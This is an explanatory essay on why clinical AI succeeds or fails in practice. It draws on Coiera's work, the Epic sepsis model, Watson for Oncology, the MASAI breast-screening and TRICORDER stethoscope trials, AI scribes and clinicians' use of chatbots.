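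Performance varied widely between hospitals. In external validations of version 1, the area under the curve ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). Even with local training, the version 2 score threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so one hospital could not safely copy another's alert setting. Wong and colleagues recommended that each institution test the model on its own patients. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using version 2, the better model, and more than 100 were still on version 1.

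### Watson for Oncology

After IBM's Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, IBM adapted it for medicine, particularly cancer. Researchers at one hospital later compared the treatments recommended by Watson for Oncology with those chosen by the hospital's tumour board, a panel of specialists. They reported 93% agreement for 638 patients with breast cancer.

Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, criticized the figure. Because some time had passed since the board made its decisions, the researchers had asked it to reconsider cases, but only those where it disagreed with Watson. Agreement could therefore rise but not fall. It was 73% before the board reconsidered. Even that figure counted a case as agreement if the board's choice appeared anywhere on Watson's secondary list of treatments "for consideration", and the paper did not give the length of that list. In 46% of cases, the board's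 choice matched the treatment Watson recommended.

People had also done much of the work. Two senior oncology fellows read the patients' cases, picked out the facts Watson needed and decided what value to enter for each. The researchers did not check whether the two would have entered the same case in the same way. Coiera suggested that the humans might have done the hard part, finding and interpreting the information, and left Watson the easier task of classifying it. He did not know how well Watson would have done without them. MYCIN's users had done a similar job in the 1970s, but people thought of Watson as a machine that could read text itself.

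The study also could not show that Watson would do as well elsewhere. All the patients came from one hospital, and the researchers had excluded four types of breast cancer for which Watson had no training. Maojo and Kulikowski raised a similar concern with Watson's developers at a public presentation. They write that in many such presentations, IBM staff described evaluations limited to a few cases in specific hospitals. They also write that the system did not achieve the results people expected. This is weaker evidence of poor transfer than there is for the sepsis model, whose performance researchers measured at several hospitals.

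### Errors that information systems create

Clinical information systems can also cause errors. Joan Ash, Marc Berg and Coiera described how in *Some Unintended Consequences of Information Technology in Health Care* (2004), drawing on their separate qualitative studies in the United States, the Netherlands and Australia. They had seen many cases in which systems meant to reduce errors seemed to encourage them.

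Some of these errors occur when people enter or retrieve information. A doctor choosing from a crowded screen can click the line next to the right one and order a drug for the wrong patient. Others occur in communication between staff, which the system is supposed to support. A doctor may enter an order and assume that a nurse has seen it, when in the past the two would have talked. And when a system gives too many automatic warnings, staff learn to dismiss them. The studies could show how such errors happen but not how often.

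Integration makes these problems matter more for AI. An order entered for the wrong patient looks like any other order to a program that reads the record. A sepsis model that is wrong about seven of every eight patients it flags also adds to the warnings that staff are already learning to ignore. Coiera saw little sign that designers had learned the lesson, and in a 2016 blog post offered to "hold a party and retire" if most clinical information systems of the day turned out to have designs that minimised harm and error caused by technology.

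## Did clinical AI come to fit clinicians' work and help patients?

Between March and June 1995, before Coiera published his 1996 essay, he and Vanessa Tombs followed eight doctors and two nurses around Frenchay hospital in Bristol for two to four hours each. *Communication behaviours in a hospital setting* (Coiera and Tombs, 1998) reported 96 attempts to use a telephone or pager in just under 30 hours, or one every 18.5 minutes. Doctors made about twice as many calls as they received. One registrar needed eight phone calls and a page, over 54 minutes, to arrange a single CT scan. About a quarter of all the calls were attempts to find out who was filling a particular role, such as the cardiac surgeon on call. Staff asked each other for information, and nobody opened a textbook or a journal while the researchers were watching.

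Coiera and Tombs suggested voicemail, mobile phones and a directory of who was on duty in which role, none of which needs AI. The study was small, and being observed probably changed how the staff behaved, since they answered all 21 pages they received but got a reply to only three of the nine they sent. There was also no evidence that the interruptions harmed patients. Still, the study illustrates the difficulty a program like MYCIN faced, because a registrar who has spent 54 minutes booking a scan is unlikely to answer 43 questions.

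### The last mile

More than 20 years later, Coiera's *The Last Mile* (2019) divided the development of medical AI into three stages. In the first mile, developers gather, label and clean the data. In the middle mile, they build algorithms and test their accuracy. The last mile is using the finished algorithm in real care and finding out whether it changes what happens to patients. Coiera thought that too much research stopped before the last mile.

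His example was thyroid cancer. Machine learning could interpret thyroid scans at least as well as specialists, which he called a technical feat. But doctors already diagnose and treat too much thyroid cancer, including tumours that would never have troubled the patient, and a program that finds more of them could lead to more unnecessary treatment. Coiera wrote that patients needed less aggressive management more than they needed better diagnosis. His 1996 complaint about the choice of problem applies here even though the program works.

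An accurate model also helps patients only if staff act on its alerts and their action works. Suppose a model detects 80% of patients with a disease, staff act on half of those alerts, and acting helps a quarter of those patients. The model then helps 10% of people with the disease, and getting staff to act on more alerts would do more good than making the model more accurate.

Coiera gave two further reasons why a good algorithm can disappoint. First, hospitals differ in their patients, staff and routines, so an algorithm may need adjusting at each one, as the Epic sepsis model did. Second, if a model correctly predicts that a patient is about to deteriorate and staff prevent it, the records will show a false alarm. His remedy was to develop AI where people will use it, testing and changing it during development.

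When Coiera wrote his textbook, few researchers had studied how AI was put to use in everyday clinical work. Most of the 55 evaluations reviewed in *Clinical Decision Support Systems* did not measure illness or deaths. Many focused on whether the software worked, although technical problems accounted for an estimated 20% or less of failures.

The chapter also gives a good example of what such evaluations can miss. A Boston hospital introduced a computer system for ordering drugs, and potentially harmful errors fell by 86% over four years. But life-threatening errors rose at first, because the order screen made it easy to request a large dose of intravenous potassium without dividing it into smaller doses. The hospital changed the screen and these errors fell to zero. A test of the program's drug knowledge would probably not have found the problem.

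### AI in Swedish breast screening

Two large randomised trials published in *The Lancet* in early 2026 give much better evidence of how AI performs in clinical practice. The first, MASAI, took place in Sweden's national breast screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues described the procedure in a 2023 interim analysis, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. After each woman's scan, the hospital's image storage system randomly assigned her to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, a deep learning program scored the scan from 1 to 10 for risk of cancer. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. On scans scored 8 or above, the program also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists looked at after reading the scan without the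 marks. The scores appeared in the radiologists' usual worklists, and a radiologist always decided whether to call the woman back.

The scores separated the scans well. Among the first 39,996 women in the AI group, 7% had a score of 10, and these women had 208 of the 244 cancers found. More than 30,000 women had scores of 1 to 7, and the radiologists found cancer in six of them.

The full trial randomised 105,934 women. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported that radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings, and the rate of false alarms was about the same.

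Finding more cancers is not necessarily good for patients, as Coiera's thyroid example shows. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and which are diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last. They tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's goal of showing that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%, but it does not establish that AI lowered it.

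Overdiagnosis remains a concern. Radiologists using AI found 68 in situ cancers, compared with 45 in the other group. These cancers have not invaded the surrounding tissue and may never do so. The number of lowest-grade ones did not increase, which is reassuring. But as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI also used one AI program, one make of scanner and one reading centre with mostly experienced radiologists. Results from elsewhere suggest that the benefit is not limited to that centre. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Korean study, with a single radiologist reading each scan, in which AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000.

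### An AI stethoscope in British general practice

The TRICORDER trial tested a stethoscope that records 15 seconds of heart sounds and electrical activity. Three algorithms check the recording for signs of a weakly pumping heart, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that can cause strokes) and valve disease. Earlier detection was needed because 70% to 80% of new heart failure diagnoses in Britain follow an emergency hospital admission, although most of those patients had seen a general practitioner earlier. These figures come from the trial's protocol, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2025).

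The trial randomly assigned 96 practices to receive the stethoscopes and 109 to carry on as usual. Staff at the practices with stethoscopes had one training session and then used the device when they saw fit. To get a result, a clinician had to connect the stethoscope to an app on their own phone, which sent the recording to algorithms in the cloud.

After 12 months, practices with the stethoscopes had not diagnosed more heart failure (rate ratio 0.94, confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02), Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) reported in the results paper of the same name. Hinze notes in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* that diagnoses of the other two conditions did not increase significantly either.

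By the end of the year, 70% of the practices had stopped using the AI stethoscope or used it rarely, according to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026). Mihir Kelshiker, one of the trial's leaders, explained in Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* that in some practices the device added steps to routine care and connected poorly with electronic records. Coiera had given almost the same reasons for the failure of early decision support systems.

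Patients whom clinicians examined with the device were about twice as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure as patients whom they did not. The comparison was not randomised, so it does not prove that the stethoscope works when clinicians use it. Clinicians presumably chose patients who were short of breath or had swollen legs, and these patients are more likely to have heart failure anyway. Statistical adjustment can remove only part of that difference. Two-thirds of the patients the device flagged for heart failure turned out not to have it after a blood test or heart scan.

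### How far does workflow explain the difference?

| | MASAI | TRICORDER |
|---|---|---|
| Unit randomised | 105,934 women | 205 practices with about 1.55 million patients |
| When the AI ran | Automatically, on every scan in the AI group | When a clinician chose to use it |
| Effect on staff | 44% fewer readings | Extra steps with a phone app |
| Detection | 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, 5.0 without | No significant change in heart failure diagnoses |

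The two trials could be read as an experiment on workflow. In Sweden, the AI analyzed existing images in software that radiologists already had open, and it reduced their workload. In Britain, it needed a new recording and took extra time. Coiera would have predicted the results.

But the trials also differed in how much clinicians used the AI. MASAI measured what happens when radiologists use it on nearly every scan, since the program scored more than 99% of them. The trial could not show whether radiologists would have chosen to use it. TRICORDER measured the effect of making the stethoscope available, and counted every patient at a practice, whether or not anyone had examined them with it. Clinicians carried out 12,725 examinations with the stethoscope, equivalent to fewer than 2% of the patients on their lists. With so little use, even an excellent device would be unlikely to change a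 practice's total much.

TRICORDER's main outcome also counted all types of heart failure, while the algorithm is designed to detect only one, in which the heart pumps weakly. The team had good reason to count them all, because practices often do not record the type, but this makes a real effect harder to see. After a positive result from the stethoscope, the patient still needed a blood test, a heart scan and a specialist's opinion. According to the protocol, only 10% of patients get through that pathway on time. By contrast, a radiologist who sees a suspicious mammogram can call the woman back directly.

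An earlier American trial is a closer comparison with TRICORDER. It randomised 120 primary care teams, with 22,641 patients, to usual care or to AI readings of electrocardiograms. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* reports that teams with the AI diagnosed a weakly pumping heart in 2.1% of patients, compared with 1.6% under usual care. So AI can improve the detection of heart disease in primary care. Doctors order electrocardiograms anyway, which supports the workflow explanation, but this trial too counted only the condition its algorithm was designed to detect.

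Most practices probably gave up on the stethoscope mainly because it fit poorly with clinicians' work. It is less clear that a better fit would have produced more diagnoses. Researchers could test this by giving some practices the same device connected to their electronic records and others the version with the phone app. The TRICORDER protocol listed such a connection as a possible remedy for low use.

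### AI that drafts the notes

Computers have both reduced and added to clinicians' paperwork. In a 1993 study cited in Coiera's chapter, doctors spent 59 minutes writing orders on a computer, compared with 26 minutes on paper. An AI scribe, which records a consultation and drafts the doctor's note, is meant to reduce this kind of burden. It is much like PEIRS, the program that drafted pathology reports, because the note has to be written anyway, the conversation supplies the data, and the doctor can correct the draft.

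*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a randomised trial at UCLA with 238 doctors in 14 specialties. A third used Microsoft's DAX, a third used a rival called Nabla, and the rest wrote notes as usual. Over two months, Nabla cut time spent on notes by 9.5% compared with usual practice, or about six minutes for a doctor who spends an hour a day on them. DAX made no significant difference to that time. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that both products may also have reduced burnout.

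A second trial, at UW Health in Wisconsin, gave 66 clinicians an AI scribe in three waves. They reported less exhaustion and disengagement but no significant increase in professional fulfilment, according to Consultant360. The clinicians knew when they had the scribe, so some of the improvement may reflect their expectations.

A larger study in 2026 compared more than 1,800 clinicians who used AI scribes with 6,770 at the same institutions who did not, and it also found only modest time savings. Rebecca Mishuris, one of the researchers, said in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* that these savings probably could not fully explain the changes in burnout. Perhaps doctors find it less tiring to correct a note than to write one, or can pay more attention to the patient.

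Scribes are a good match for Coiera's advice to fit software to existing work. But these studies mainly measured clinicians' time and well-being, so they don't show whether patients get better care.

### Chatbots that doctors choose for themselves

Doctors can open a general chatbot on a phone without the hospital buying, installing or connecting anything. These chatbots use large language models, which generate text in reply to ordinary written questions. As with MYCIN, the doctor has to type in any patient information the chatbot uses. If lack of integration had been enough to stop doctors using AI, it should have stopped them using these chatbots too.

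This weakens the case for integration as a condition of use and fits better with another of Coiera's views, that people will use a system if they see a benefit in it. The hospital study from 1995 suggests what the benefit might be. Coiera and Tombs thought that staff might prefer to ask a colleague rather than look something up because clinical problems are often poorly defined and talking helps to clarify them. A chatbot offers something like that conversation without interrupting anyone.

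Voluntary use is poor evidence of benefit, though. Sánchez found only one randomised trial of AI in open-ended diagnosis, in which doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily have been chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Current models are much stronger, but a better model might not have helped these doctors, who already had access to one that outscored them. They may have asked it the wrong questions or disregarded its answers, either of which would be a last-mile problem.

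Doctors can also trust AI too much. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled doctors who had been trained in how AI works.

### AI that works without a clinician's check

*Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes most medical AI as support for healthcare workers in their normal duties. This arrangement depends on clinicians still being able to notice when the AI is wrong. In one before-and-after study that Sánchez reviews, doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had routinely used AI. The study is a warning, but not firm evidence that using AI caused the drop, because something else may have changed over the same period.

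Some AI does more than support clinicians. Sánchez describes a trial in which a deep learning system examined 900 people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, without a specialist checking its readings. The system detected the disease in 87% of the people who had it and correctly cleared 91% of those who did not.

An AI that prescribed drugs on its own would go further. A physician might approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, review each one after it was issued for the next 400, and then check only a sample.

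Fit with a doctor's work would largely stop mattering, because no doctor would be involved for most patients. It would matter instead whether the early checks caught a problem. If the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in 200, the chance of at least one such mistake would be about 39% in the first 100 patients and 92% in the first 500. For a mistake that affected one patient in 2,000, the chance would be only 22% in the first 500.
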